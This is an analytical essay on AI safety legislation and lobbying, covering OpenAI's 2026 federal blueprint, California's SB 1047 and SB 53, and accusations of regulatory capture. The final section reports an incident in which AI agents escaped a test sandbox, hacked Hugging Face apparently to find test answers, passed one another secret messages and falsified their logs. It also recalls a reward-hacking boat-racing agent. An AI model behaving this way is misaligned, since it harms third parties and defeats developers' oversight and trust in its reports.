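OpenAI's later positions on American law also tended to favour lighter rules. In 2024 it opposed SB 1047, a Californian safety bill that the governor vetoed. In March 2025 it asked the White House for federal preemption of state AI laws in exchange for the companies' voluntary cooperation. In June 2026 Altman urged lawmakers to reject government approval of models before release and to fund testing by the Commerce Department instead, according to *Sam Altman tells Congress to fund AI testing* (Stanciuc, 2026).

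That month, OpenAI set out its plan for a federal law in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*. The law would turn the common features of California's, New York's and Illinois's frontier safety laws into national rules and override state laws on the same risks. OpenAI calls this "reverse federalism". The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department body, would evaluate the most capable models.

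| | Altman's plan, May 2023 | OpenAI's blueprint, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Computation or capability, no figure | The "most capable" models, no figure |
| Before release | A licence, and tests the model must pass | An evaluation by CAISI |
| Could the government stop a release? | Yes | No |
| Outside checks | Independent audits | Annual audits and periodic technical assessments |
| State safety laws | Not mentioned | Overridden where they cover the same risks |

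Khan (2026) goes through the blueprint provision by provision in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a markup for the Institute for Security and Technology. Under the blueprint, CAISI could recommend changes to a model, but the developer would decide whether to release it. The developer would have to publish the findings and its response, and would remain liable for severe harms. Khan thinks this arrangement would work for most of the framework but is weakest against catastrophes, because a lawsuit cannot undo one. If CAISI missed its deadline for lack of staff or equipment, the developer could release the model without penalty, so the requirement would have less force when the agency was busy.

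Khan also finds that the blueprint describes preemption in far more detail than the methods for measuring risk, the thresholds or the institutions that would assess the models. This is a little unfair, since preemption takes up only a sentence or two and OpenAI wants it once the federal framework is "in place". The scope of "the same frontier safety risks" is also vague, and Khan expects years of litigation over it. But Congress can override state laws with a single vote, while it would take years to develop reliable evaluations and train enough assessors. If Congress overrode the state laws first, companies would be free of them before any federal rules worked.

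Some parts of the blueprint could hurt challengers. OpenAI wrote that the law should not lock "today's industry structure" in place, but without a threshold, nobody can say which companies the law would protect. Khan compares the audits and evaluations to a tollbooth that a startup reaches when it begins developing frontier models. The leading companies could comply more easily. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) notes that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts for a complicated certification process.

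The blueprint would also bar federal agencies from using unevaluated frontier systems, which might leave them with few suppliers, all of them established. CAISI would work with developers on ways to measure recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. Khan regards this work as the companies' most durable source of influence, because whoever shapes the measurement helps decide which models count as dangerous.

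### Weaker rules or different ones

OpenAI could reply that it never wanted weaker rules, only rules based on how dangerous a model is rather than how many uses it has. A company can consistently want strict rules for a model that could help make a biological weapon and light ones for a model that drafts job advertisements. This explanation is plausible for the EU's draft AI Act, which would have imposed heavy duties on GPT-3 because people could use it for many purposes, even though it was not very capable.

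In 2023 Altman said that the models of the day did not need a licence but that much more powerful ones would. Those models have since arrived or come much closer. Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, writes in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026) that AI agents can now do some research tasks that would take skilled people several days. By Altman's reasoning, the argument for a licence had become stronger by June 2026, yet OpenAI was asking for an evaluator that could not refuse one. The new proposal covers the same models at the same stage but without the power to stop them, so it is a weaker rule.

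OpenAI may have had a respectable reason for the change. An understaffed licensing agency could hold up harmless models for months, and Altman had already warned in 2023 that regulation might slow American companies while China moved ahead. Those concerns would justify a fast procedure with a strict deadline, but they do not obviously justify letting a company release a model that the government has tested and found dangerous.

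In September 2026, OpenAI returned to asking for stricter rules. Lehane called for mandatory national safety rules for the "handful" of leading laboratories, and acknowledged that the company now backed some bills it had previously declined to endorse. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that OpenAI supported the FRONTIER Act, which would make companies submit their technology to outside review. OpenAI also wanted a legal duty to notify any organisation whose security a model breaches during testing, and said it would work with other laboratories on shared technical standards.

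Lehane's endorsement of the four California bills was a smaller concession. All four had already passed the legislature. One sets rules for AI auditors, another creates a process for designating independent assessors, and a third makes gene-synthesis companies screen orders. Only the fourth, on chatbots that act as companions to children and teenagers, puts substantial duties on a company like OpenAI. OpenAI says it already has some of the protections that bill requires.

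Meanwhile OpenAI's president had given money to a super PAC (a political group that can spend unlimited sums on elections) that was working to override state AI laws. Stan (2026), in *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue*, contrasts that spending with the company's praise for the states. The donations are not company policy, but the blueprint and the super PAC's goal would both take decisions away from the states.

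Corrosive capture describes this record better than a barrier to entry does. OpenAI made its most demanding proposal, the licence, when Congress had no bill close to passing, but it asked for lighter duties in Brussels, where a law was well advanced. By Carpenter and Moss's standard, capture remains unproven. The white paper shows what OpenAI intended, and the European text changed in the direction it wanted, but nobody has shown that the company caused the change or that the change harmed the public.

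This episode gives less support to the idea of a race to the top. The state laws that OpenAI wants to make national spread the leading companies' safety practices to other companies. But Altman had asked the government to go beyond those practices, and OpenAI later dropped the part of his request that could have stopped its own releases. Anthropic included the power to stop releases in its own proposal, eight days after OpenAI's blueprint appeared.

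## California's vetoed bill of 2024, SB 1047

State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. Early versions would have let California sue an AI company over poor safety precautions before anyone had been harmed. Anthropic asked the state to remove that power and later gave the amended bill cautious support, while OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29.

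### What the bill required

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered a model if its training took more than 10^26 FLOP and cost more than $100 million at market prices for cloud computing. A company that fine-tuned a covered model, meaning it trained the model further on new data, became a covered developer itself if the extra training took at least 3 × 10^25 FLOP and cost more than $10 million.

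From 2027 a state agency could have changed the computation figures, but the dollar figures would have risen only with inflation. As computing grew cheaper, the dollar test would more often have determined whether the law covered a model. If the price of 10^26 FLOP had fallen to $40 million, for example, a model would have needed about 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP before the law applied.

A covered developer had duties at three stages:

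- Before training, it had to secure the model against theft, be able to shut it down, and publish a safety framework explaining how it would test for "critical harm" and when it would order a shutdown.
- Before release, it had to run the tests, keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat them, and take reasonable care to install safeguards. It could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.
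- Afterwards, it had to hire an outside auditor every year from 2026, send the attorney general a signed statement of compliance, and report safety incidents within 72 hours.

SB 1047 defined critical harm to include mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The definition also covered mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, or from a model that acted with little supervision and did something that would be a crime if a person did it. Other grave harms of similar severity also counted.

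If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the attorney general could seek a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, and up to 30% for later violations. For the cheapest covered model, these maximums were $10 million and $30 million, in addition to damages. A court deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care could compare the quality of the developer's safety framework with those of companies with similar models.

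### Supporters and opponents

Google told lawmakers that the bill would make California "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions" for AI, according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024). Meta said the bill would deter innovation. More than 130 startup founders joined Y Combinator, a company that funds and trains startups, in signing a letter against it.

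OpenAI (2024) wrote to Wiener that only the federal government had the expertise to deal with weapons of mass destruction, and that a patchwork of state laws would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California. A year earlier, Altman had asked the US Senate for safety tests and independent audits, both of which SB 1047 required. Wiener replied that OpenAI "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill" (Silicon Republic, *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation*, 2024). He was nearly right, since OpenAI objected to who would enforce the safety frameworks but hardly mentioned what they had to contain.

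The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024), which had investments in nearly 100 AI developers, wrote the fullest version of the barrier-to-entry argument. In early August, it told Wiener that big companies have "armies of lawyers", while startups would have to pay for outside counsel. It argued that the $100 million test would not protect startups, because several it had funded had already raised more than that to train models.

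This is a fair point about a few very well-funded startups, which are also the most likely to challenge OpenAI or Google. They could probably have afforded to comply, though. If compliance cost $5 million a year, that would be at most 5% of the cost of training a covered model. The firm was also wrong to warn that three existing models already exceeded the threshold. It compared the total compute used to train those models with the bill's threshold for fine-tuning, 3 × 10^25 FLOP. The threshold for training a new model was more than three times higher.

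Most startups would never train a covered model, but many build on open-weight models that larger companies give away. Meta argued that developers would stop releasing such models for fear of being held responsible for what others did with them. Mozilla (2024), writing with the open-source AI groups EleutherAI and Hugging Face, said the bill would directly harm the researchers and small businesses that depend on open technology. Andrew Ng, who in 2023 had accused large companies of stirring up fear to hurt open source, also opposed the bill.

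Wiener's amendments in August addressed part of this objection. Anyone who spent less than $10 million on fine-tuning would have no duties as a developer, and the duty to shut a model down would apply only to copies under the developer's control. But the original developer would still have to take reasonable care that other people's modified versions did not cause critical harm. The policy writer Dean Ball argued in *SB 1047 is Amended* that users could trick nearly any existing model into giving instructions for a cyberattack. He also thought the annual compliance statement would force open-weight developers to declare that their models were less secure than closed ones.

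The open-source objection therefore had some merit, but the legal risk fell on companies that could spend $100 million on a model and then give it away, which in 2024 mainly meant Meta. Startups would have suffered if Meta had responded by not releasing its best models openly.

Supporters included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Fortune (2024) reported that Elon Musk, whose company xAI was building its own frontier models, also backed the bill but called it a "tough call". Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, liked its protection for whistleblowers. He told reporters that in 2022 Microsoft had given a few thousand users in India an early OpenAI model without approval, and that under SB 1047 an employee would either have reported this promptly or had no need to.

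### Anthropic's two letters

On July 23 Anthropic (2024) told the Assembly Appropriations Committee that it did not support the bill as written, but would support it if the committee made all the changes it listed. It wanted the state to require each company to publish a safety framework, but to let the company decide what the framework contained. Under its proposal, the state could act before any harm occurred only if a company failed to publish or follow its framework, lied about it, or created an imminent risk of catastrophe. After a catastrophe, a company whose poor framework had contributed would share the liability, even if someone else had misused the model.

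Anthropic's main reason was that nobody yet knew which precautions worked. Its own safety framework, the first in the industry, was less than a year old. The company's leaders had spent months drafting it and still found many ambiguities when they first applied it to a product launch. Anthropic wrote that a new agency with no experience building frontier models might impose useless requirements or harm startups. It also hoped that a narrower bill would win over some opponents.

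Wiener amended the bill on August 15. *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, by Calvin, a lawyer at one of the bill's sponsors, describes the changes. The table compares Anthropic's main requests with the text the legislature passed.

| Anthropic's request | Result |
|---|---|
| Very little enforcement before harm | Partly adopted: penalties only for harm or an imminent threat, but the attorney general could still seek a court order over any violation |
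| Weigh the quality of a company's safety framework when judging its care | Adopted |
| Abolish the proposed Frontier Model Division | Adopted, but an existing agency took over some of its powers |
| Remove the penalty of perjury for false statements | Adopted |
| Remove a rule on uniform prices for computing and AI models | Adopted |
| Set the fine-tuning test at $10 million or 10% of the original model's cost, whichever is greater | $10 million |
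| Stop requiring developers to specify exact tests before training | Adopted, but they had to record the tests before release |
| Allow 15 days to report an incident instead of 72 hours | Rejected |
| Remove identity checks on large cloud customers | Rejected |
| Limit whistleblower protection to false statements and breaches of the framework | Rejected |
| Remove the catch-all clause on other grave harms | Rejected |

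California's next attempt, SB 53, did allow 15 days, according to KQED.

On August 21, the date of OpenAI's letter, Anthropic (2024) wrote to Newsom that the bill was now about halfway between the original and the version Anthropic had asked for. The company thought the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but it was not certain and did not ask Newsom to sign. It especially valued the duty to be honest about safety frameworks, because nothing then stopped a company from misleading the public about its tests. It still worried about the rules for auditors and the attorney general's power to seek court orders.

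### A barrier to entry or a weaker rule

OpenAI and Google opposed SB 1047, although they already had safety frameworks similar to those the bill required. That requirement would have demanded little new work from them and forced laggards to catch up. Their opposition is strong evidence against the simple version of the capture theory, because large developers should have welcomed a bill that mainly sheltered them. It is also a problem for the idea of a race to the top, because both companies had adopted the practice voluntarily but did not want this law to make it compulsory. They may have disliked the bill's audits and liability, which went beyond what they were already doing.

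Most of Anthropic's requests also suggest that it was not seeking a barrier to entry. Its version of the fine-tuning test would have exempted more companies, and it wanted the state agency to be able to raise the computation threshold but not lower it. Its request to remove the rule on uniform prices is an exception. That rule was meant to stop sellers of computing and AI models from discriminating among customers, so its removal suited any large seller, including Anthropic. Calvin writes that startups had complained about the rule too.

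Anthropic could have gained more from the clause on the quality of safety frameworks. If courts compare companies' frameworks with one another, a company that improves its own makes its competitors' look worse, and they must improve theirs or face greater legal risk. This legal pressure creates a race to the top, but it also raises rivals' costs, and the company with the most developed framework faces the least risk.

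Critics concerned about safety had a different complaint. *Re: Anthropic's suggested SB-1047 amendments*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argued that without lawsuits over inadequate plans, the bill would lose its main means of preventing a catastrophe in advance. One reader added that liability cannot deter a disaster bigger than the company that causes it. If p is the chance of a disaster, D the damage and A everything the company owns, then

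expected liability = p × min(A, D)

Suppose a developer is worth $5 billion and a precaution would cut the chance of a $400 billion disaster by 0.1 percentage points. The precaution would save the public $400 million on average but save the company only $5 million, so a company that cared only about money would refuse to spend $6 million on it. Compulsory insurance or penalties for taking the risk can close this gap. In August Anthropic mentioned insurance rules as one possible incentive, but it had not asked for them in July.

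Anthropic's timetable is also hard to reconcile with its argument for patience. The company told Newsom that serious misuse might be possible in as little as one to three years, and that detailed rules could make sense in perhaps two or three. On those estimates, California might have started learning to enforce such rules only after the danger had arrived. Anthropic was still right that reliable tests were scarce in 2024, and a bad standard written into law can be hard to remove.

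The changes weakened a rule that would have bound Anthropic, so its lobbying is better described as corrosive capture than as a barrier to entry. But the company was asking for more regulation than existed at the time, and the new liability it proposed could have cost it a great deal. It hoped to win over opponents but mostly failed. After the amendments, the California Chamber of Commerce's *Floor Alert* (2024) still urged a no vote and said that "no amount of fine-tuning" could repair the bill. OpenAI announced its opposition six days after the amendments.

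### Newsom's veto

The Assembly passed the bill by 49 votes to 15 (Office of Senator Scott Wiener, *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*), and the Senate approved the final version the next day. In his veto message, Newsom (2024) argued that the bill regulated models based on their cost and computation rather than the risks they posed. He wrote that a smaller, specialised model might be as dangerous as a large one, or more so, and that a law that ignored it could give the public "a false sense of security".

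He also objected that the bill ignored how people used a model. He said it would apply strict standards to even a large system's most basic functions, whether or not the system made critical decisions, handled sensitive data or operated in a high-risk setting. IBM had made a similar case to the Senate in 2023. Regulating AI by its use suits software that screens job applicants, but it does little to stop a terrorist from getting a general-purpose chatbot's help with a weapon, which was the kind of danger Wiener had in mind.

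In his veto message, Newsom agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. He also rejected OpenAI's central argument, writing that a California-only approach "may well be warranted" if Congress did nothing. But he wrote that any such law had to rest on evidence about what AI systems could do, and that SB 1047 did not. The companies that lobbied against the bill got the result they wanted, but the message is poor evidence that OpenAI's letter persuaded him.

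Newsom's point about small models was correct but incomplete. The bill would have missed a dangerous model that cost $90 million to train, and the agency could not have closed that gap by lowering the computation threshold. But Wiener had included the $100 million test to protect startups. Extending the bill to cheaper models would have imposed on startups the costs Andreessen Horowitz had complained about.

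## California's SB 53 and David Sacks's accusation of October 2025

Newsom signed Scott Wiener's second AI safety bill, SB 53, on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after vetoing the first, SB 1047. Anthropic had endorsed SB 53 three weeks earlier. The law requires the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. It leaves out SB 1047's yearly audits, shutdown requirement and ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models. Two weeks after the signing, David Sacks accused Anthropic of regulatory capture. SB 53 is a good test of the accusation because it was the most important AI law that Anthropic had publicly backed.

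### Clark's essay and the replies to it

The quarrel began with *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (Clark, 2025), an essay that does not mention SB 53. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic who led its policy work, published it on October 13 after giving it as a talk in Berkeley. He compared humanity to a child who sees frightening shapes in a dark bedroom. The child turns on the light and finds a pile of clothes, but people who look closely at AI, Clark wrote, find "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine".

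Clark gave several reasons for being afraid. Anthropic's newest model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, showed more signs of being aware of its own situation than earlier models had. In 2016, at OpenAI, he and Dario Amodei had described an AI that learned to play a boat-racing game by driving its boat in circles and setting it on fire, because that scored more points than finishing the race. Clark thought language models trained to be helpful had the same basic problem. AI systems were also starting to write parts of the code used to build their successors.

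He made the modest request that the public force AI companies to share data about jobs, monitor their products' effects on mental health, and publish details about systems that pursue the wrong goals. But he also said that "a public crisis gives policymakers air cover for more ambitious things", which a suspicious reader could take as a plan to frighten people and then legislate.

On X the next day, Sacks accused Anthropic of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He said the company was mainly responsible for a frenzy of state regulation that was damaging startups. Clark replied that working with startups had changed Anthropic's views on regulation and shown it the importance of a federal standard. On October 20, LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman called Anthropic "one of the good guys".

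Hoffman's venture capital firm, Greylock, has a stake in Anthropic, so his praise is weak evidence. Sacks co-founded the venture firm Craft Ventures, and in November 2025 the New York Times counted 708 technology investments in his holdings, at least 449 of them in companies with ties to AI. His spokeswoman denied that he had a conflict of interest. Both men may still be sincere, Hoffman in admiring Anthropic and Sacks in believing that regulation hurts AI startups.

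Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, responded in a statement published by Anthropic on October 21. He wrote that the company preferred a single federal standard but could not wait for Congress, so it had supported "a carefully designed bill in California". The bill exempted companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue, and Anthropic had proposed an early version of that exemption. He also argued that hurting startups would make no sense, because tens of thousands of them were Anthropic's customers.

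The argument about customers holds for a startup that builds a product on Claude, but it doesn't apply to one trying to build a better model than Claude, which is the kind of company a barrier to entry would keep out. Whether SB 53 is such a barrier depends on its text.

### What the law requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier developer as a company that has used, or intends to use, more than 10^26 FLOP to train a general-purpose model, including any later fine-tuning by the same company. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. In practice, large developers include OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic.

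| Duty | Large frontier developer | Smaller frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Publish it, follow it and review it every year | None |
| Report with each new model | Basic facts, plus summaries of risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators | Basic facts, such as release date and intended uses |
| Risks from using its own models internally | Send the state a summary every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses | None |
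| Critical safety incidents | Report to the state within 15 days | Same |
| False or misleading statements | Banned, about catastrophic risk and about its own framework | Banned, about catastrophic risk |
| Whistleblowers | No retaliation, and an anonymous way to report concerns internally | No retaliation |
| Civil penalty | Up to $1 million per violation | None |

Under SB 53, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

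The safety framework must cover ten subjects, including how the company decides that a model has become dangerous, what it then does, how it uses outside assessors and how it protects unreleased models from theft. The law leaves the answers to the company. According to a California Assembly analysis, the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for these disclosures.

Four kinds of event count as critical safety incidents:

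- theft of, tampering with or unauthorised access to a model's parameters that leads to death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and outside a test designed to provoke such deception

If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the company has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police.

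SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess or address the risk of critical safety incidents when they report concerns to the attorney general, a federal authority or a superior. If an employee shows that a report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. These rules apply to every frontier developer, and an employee who wins in court can recover legal fees.

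Amendments weakened the bill in its last weeks. According to an analysis by the California Legislature, they cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, limited some categories of incident to those that cause actual harm, and made companies' assessments of internal use confidential. *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry. This looks like corrosive capture, although this evidence does not show which companies wanted which change.

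### The voluntary frameworks that came first

SB 53 made it compulsory to publish a safety framework, which several companies already did. Anthropic published the first in September 2023. It sorted models into levels by how dangerous they were and listed the safeguards that had to be ready at each level. OpenAI published a framework that December, and Google DeepMind published one in May 2024. The same month, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised governments that they would publish frameworks and would not develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below limits they had set. Meta published its framework in February 2025.

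This is some of the best evidence for a race to the top. The practice of publishing safety policies spread from Anthropic to its main rivals in about a year and a half, and California's legislature made it a legal duty seven months later. But Anthropic's example was not the only cause. The research group METR had promoted the idea from the start, and the British government had asked companies to publish safety policies before its 2023 summit.

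Lawmakers described the bill in much the same way. Its text says that the major developers had already made safety frameworks an industry best practice, but that not all of them reported enough. A California Senate press release says SB 53 puts voluntary commitments into law "to establish a level playing field". Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law* calls it an attempt to turn years of voluntary promises into public accountability.

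The added cost for a large company is therefore whatever the law requires beyond what the company already did. It has to send summaries to the state, set up a channel for anonymous complaints, have lawyers check each public statement and accept the risk of a fine. Public debate over SB 53 has lacked a good estimate of that cost. It can hardly be large for a company that was already testing its models and publishing the results, and the fines are small. Amodei put Anthropic's revenue at a yearly rate of $7 billion in October 2025. At that rate, the company took in $1 million every 75 minutes. A company with revenue just above the $500 million threshold would take in the same amount in about 17 hours.

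Some opponents of stricter regulation agree that the burden is light. *More on SB 53*, a blog post that calls parts of SB 1047 impossible to comply with, describes SB 53 as "less onerous". The Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, approves in *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* of requiring disclosure and incident reports instead of imposing technical requirements or official approval before release.

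SB 53's low compliance costs weaken Sacks's accusation, because raising rivals' costs is profitable only if the rule pushes up prices. The law adds little to the costs of OpenAI, Google or Meta and gives no company a reason to leave the market, so it should hardly affect prices. Anthropic might still gain in other ways, because the law could reassure customers or satisfy legislators who would otherwise pass something stricter. But the low costs also make Anthropic's endorsement poor evidence of self-sacrifice, since the law mostly required it to continue what it was already doing.

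### Who proposed the exemption for small companies

Amodei's description of the exemption was slightly wrong. A company with less than $500 million in revenue is still covered if it has trained a model using more than 10^26 FLOP. It must publish a short report with each model, report critical safety incidents and not retaliate against whistleblowers. But the attorney general cannot seek the law's civil penalties from such a company, and the vast majority of startups use far less compute than that threshold.

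Amodei's claim that Anthropic proposed an early version is better supported. In July 2025 the company published *The Need for Transparency in Frontier AI*, which proposed a transparency law that would exempt smaller developers. Its example cutoffs were about $100 million in annual revenue or about $1 billion in annual spending on research or capital. The late amendments to SB 53 added the lighter duties for companies under $500 million about two months later. This order of events fits Amodei's account but does not prove that the legislature took the idea from Anthropic.

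Anthropic's version would have exempted fewer companies than the law does, because its revenue cutoff was a fifth as high and it included a spending test. That test would have covered a new laboratory that had raised billions from investors and sold almost nothing. SB 53 gives such a laboratory only the lighter duties. A critic could say that this is the kind of competitor Anthropic had most reason to fear. The spending test is sensible on safety grounds, because a model's danger doesn't depend on whether it has earned money. Anthropic endorsed the final bill, although its exemption was more generous to Anthropic's challengers than the one the company had suggested.

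### Was Anthropic "principally responsible"?

Anthropic did influence SB 53. Amodei wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* in early 2026 that the company had helped craft it and New York's similar RAISE Act. Anthropic had also opposed a ten-year federal ban on state AI laws. The Senate removed the ban from a budget bill by 99 votes to 1, so it would have failed even without Anthropic's opposition.

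People outside Anthropic started the push for AI safety legislation in California. Wiener introduced SB 1047 in 2024, and Anthropic at first declined to support it. The California Legislature's September 2025 bill analysis lists three advocacy groups as SB 53's sponsors: Economic Security California Action, Encode and Secure AI Project. Much of the bill's approach came from an expert group that Newsom appointed after he vetoed SB 1047. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which that group wrote, recommended what it called a "trust but verify" approach.

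One of that group's three leaders, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, later went to work for Anthropic. He also co-wrote *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report on how to carry out SB 53 that lists where its contributors now work. Another co-author has joined the California office that receives companies' incident reports, and one of the report's advisers has gone to OpenAI. Such moves between government, research and industry are a common channel of influence. They are a reason to watch how California enforces the law, but Cuéllar's later job does not show that Anthropic shaped the group's advice.

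Sacks had stronger support for his claim that one state's law encourages others. Newsom described SB 53 as a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, and New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws. But many of the state bills that worried startups in 2025 dealt with chatbots, hiring software or faked images, which SB 53 does not cover.

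### How startups could still end up paying

Sacks's case could hold even if the law doesn't cover startups today. He could argue more carefully that startups will pay through their suppliers and customers, that the law's thresholds may be lowered, and that many state laws together cost more than any one of them.

A startup that buys access to Claude or ChatGPT might pay more if Anthropic or OpenAI passed on the cost of compliance, but probably only slightly more. Suppose SB 53 cost Anthropic $20 million a year, which is surely a high estimate for a law that mostly requires documents. Spread over $7 billion of revenue, that would raise prices by about 0.3%, so a startup with a $1 million bill would pay roughly $2,900 more.

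SB 53 also places little burden on startups that modify open-weight models. SB 1047 would have made a company a covered developer for large-scale fine-tuning of someone else's model. On the most natural reading of SB 53, a company becomes a frontier developer only if its own training passes 10^26 FLOP. The law doesn't create liability for what other people do with a modified model, whereas Meta's main complaint about SB 1047 was that it would.

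Pressure from business customers is harder to rule out. They may start to demand safety frameworks even from suppliers the law does not cover, much as websites favoured Google after the GDPR. This effect is plausible, but no study has yet looked for it in AI after SB 53.

The thresholds could change too. From 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer, but changing them would take another act of the legislature. The department must try to keep the law aimed at well-resourced developers at the frontier, which could mean raising the computation threshold as easily as lowering it. Still, SB 53's findings support the worry that the law is a first step. They state that smaller companies' models may one day pose catastrophic risks and that "additional legislation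 may be needed at that time".

The law will tighten somewhat without another vote. As computing gets cheaper, more companies will be able to reach 10^26 FLOP, and the law does not adjust its $500 million revenue threshold for inflation. If prices rise by 3% a year, that threshold will be worth about $370 million in today's money after ten years. A company newly covered because computing got cheaper would have only the lighter duties until its revenue passed the threshold, so the change will be slow and poses little threat to small startups.

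The objection about many state laws depends on how much they differ. Let F be the cost of writing a safety framework and setting up the staff and procedures behind it, and a the cost of adapting them to one state's rules. If n states adopt similar laws, a company pays

total cost = F + n × a

It pays n × F only if every state's requirements are entirely different. With F at $4 million, a at $0.5 million and three states, the total is $5.5 million instead of $12 million.

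So far the laws are similar. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) finds that California, New York and Illinois all base their laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus on published frameworks that also includes bills in Michigan and Massachusetts. But the details vary. New York requires incident reports within 72 hours, a shorter deadline than California's, so a company that operates in both states has to meet it. SB 53 reduces the variation a little by overriding local rules on catastrophic risk within California. It also lets the state accept reports made under an equivalent federal rule, if one is ever adopted.

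These overlapping duties fall mostly on large companies. OpenAI or Anthropic can therefore fairly complain about a patchwork of frontier safety laws, but the patchwork is weak evidence that Anthropic was damaging startups. By Carpenter and Moss's standard of proof, Sacks showed a possible motive and little else. SB 53 spares most startups, burdens Anthropic's main rivals about as much as Anthropic itself, and became weaker before it reached the governor.

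### What happens when a company changes its framework

For defenders of SB 53, a different problem is that the law requires a company to follow its own safety framework but allows it to rewrite the framework at any time. A race to the top should keep competition from eroding the leaders' safety practices. Under SB 53, a company that makes a material change to its framework must only publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

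Anthropic changed its safety framework in February 2026. Since 2023, the company had promised to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place for a more dangerous model. It dropped its commitment to a unilateral pause, arguing that the world would not be safer if a careful company stopped while its competitors carried on.

Under SB 53, it would have been an offence for Anthropic to keep the old promise on its website while ignoring it, or to mislead people about whether it was complying. It also could not remove the promise without telling anyone. But the law does not require a company to promise a pause. A company's framework must describe how it weighs its safeguards when it decides whether to release a model, and the company can truthfully say that it also considers what its competitors are doing.

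There are good reasons to allow revision. A rule that froze Anthropic's 2023 text would also have frozen its ambiguities and mistakes. Ziosi and colleagues present SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later policy while AI is changing quickly, which only works if companies can learn. But a company can also use that freedom to drop a commitment just when keeping it becomes expensive.

KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* cites a report card in which the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development if their models crossed certain thresholds. SB 53 did not include the most demanding part of the voluntary system, the Seoul promise not to develop models whose risks could not be controlled.

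The law may even encourage vagueness, because a company can be fined for skipping a specific test it promised, while a breach of a promise to "consider appropriate measures" is hard to prove. SB 1047 would have countered this by letting courts compare a company's framework with those of its peers, but SB 53 has no such provision. Greater legal risk for more exact promises is an odd result for a law that is supposed to favour Anthropic, and it does not help a race to the top.

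### Compliance and enforcement in 2026

SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026, and the first public accusation of a violation came within six weeks. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, said that OpenAI had broken its own safety framework by releasing the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI had rated the model a "high" risk for cybersecurity, the first to reach that level. OpenAI's framework required safeguards at that level to stop a model from deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and the Midas Project said OpenAI had not put them in place.

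OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only for a model that could also work on its own for long periods, which it believed this one could not. It admitted that it had no definitive test for this ability and relied on substitutes. It also conceded that the framework was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the meaning in the safety report released with the model. Nathan Calvin of Encode, one of SB 53's sponsors, did not find the wording ambiguous.

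Calling the new reading a clarification mattered because a material change to the framework would have required a published revision with reasons. The attorney general's office told Nolan it was committed to enforcing the law but would not say whether it was investigating. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, said a violation would be especially embarrassing because the law required so little: choosing a safety plan, being honest about it and not breaking it.

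A much more serious incident followed in July, when OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with their usual safety filters switched off. According to KQED, the models found an unknown flaw in the one service that connected their isolated test environment to the outside. They reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models, apparently to look for the answers to the test. Mission Local reports that about 700 AI agents took part. Some left one another secret messages and falsified parts of their activity logs.

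OpenAI did not have to report any of this under SB 53. An official of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services told a state Assembly hearing on August 10 that the attack "did not meet the threshold". Nobody had died or been hurt, and the damage was far below $1 billion. KQED's additional claim that the law excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running is less certain, because the text excludes only tests designed to provoke deception, and OpenAI's was designed to measure hacking. A stricter official might have argued that agents that falsify their logs are deceiving their developer, but would still have had to show that catastrophic risk had increased.

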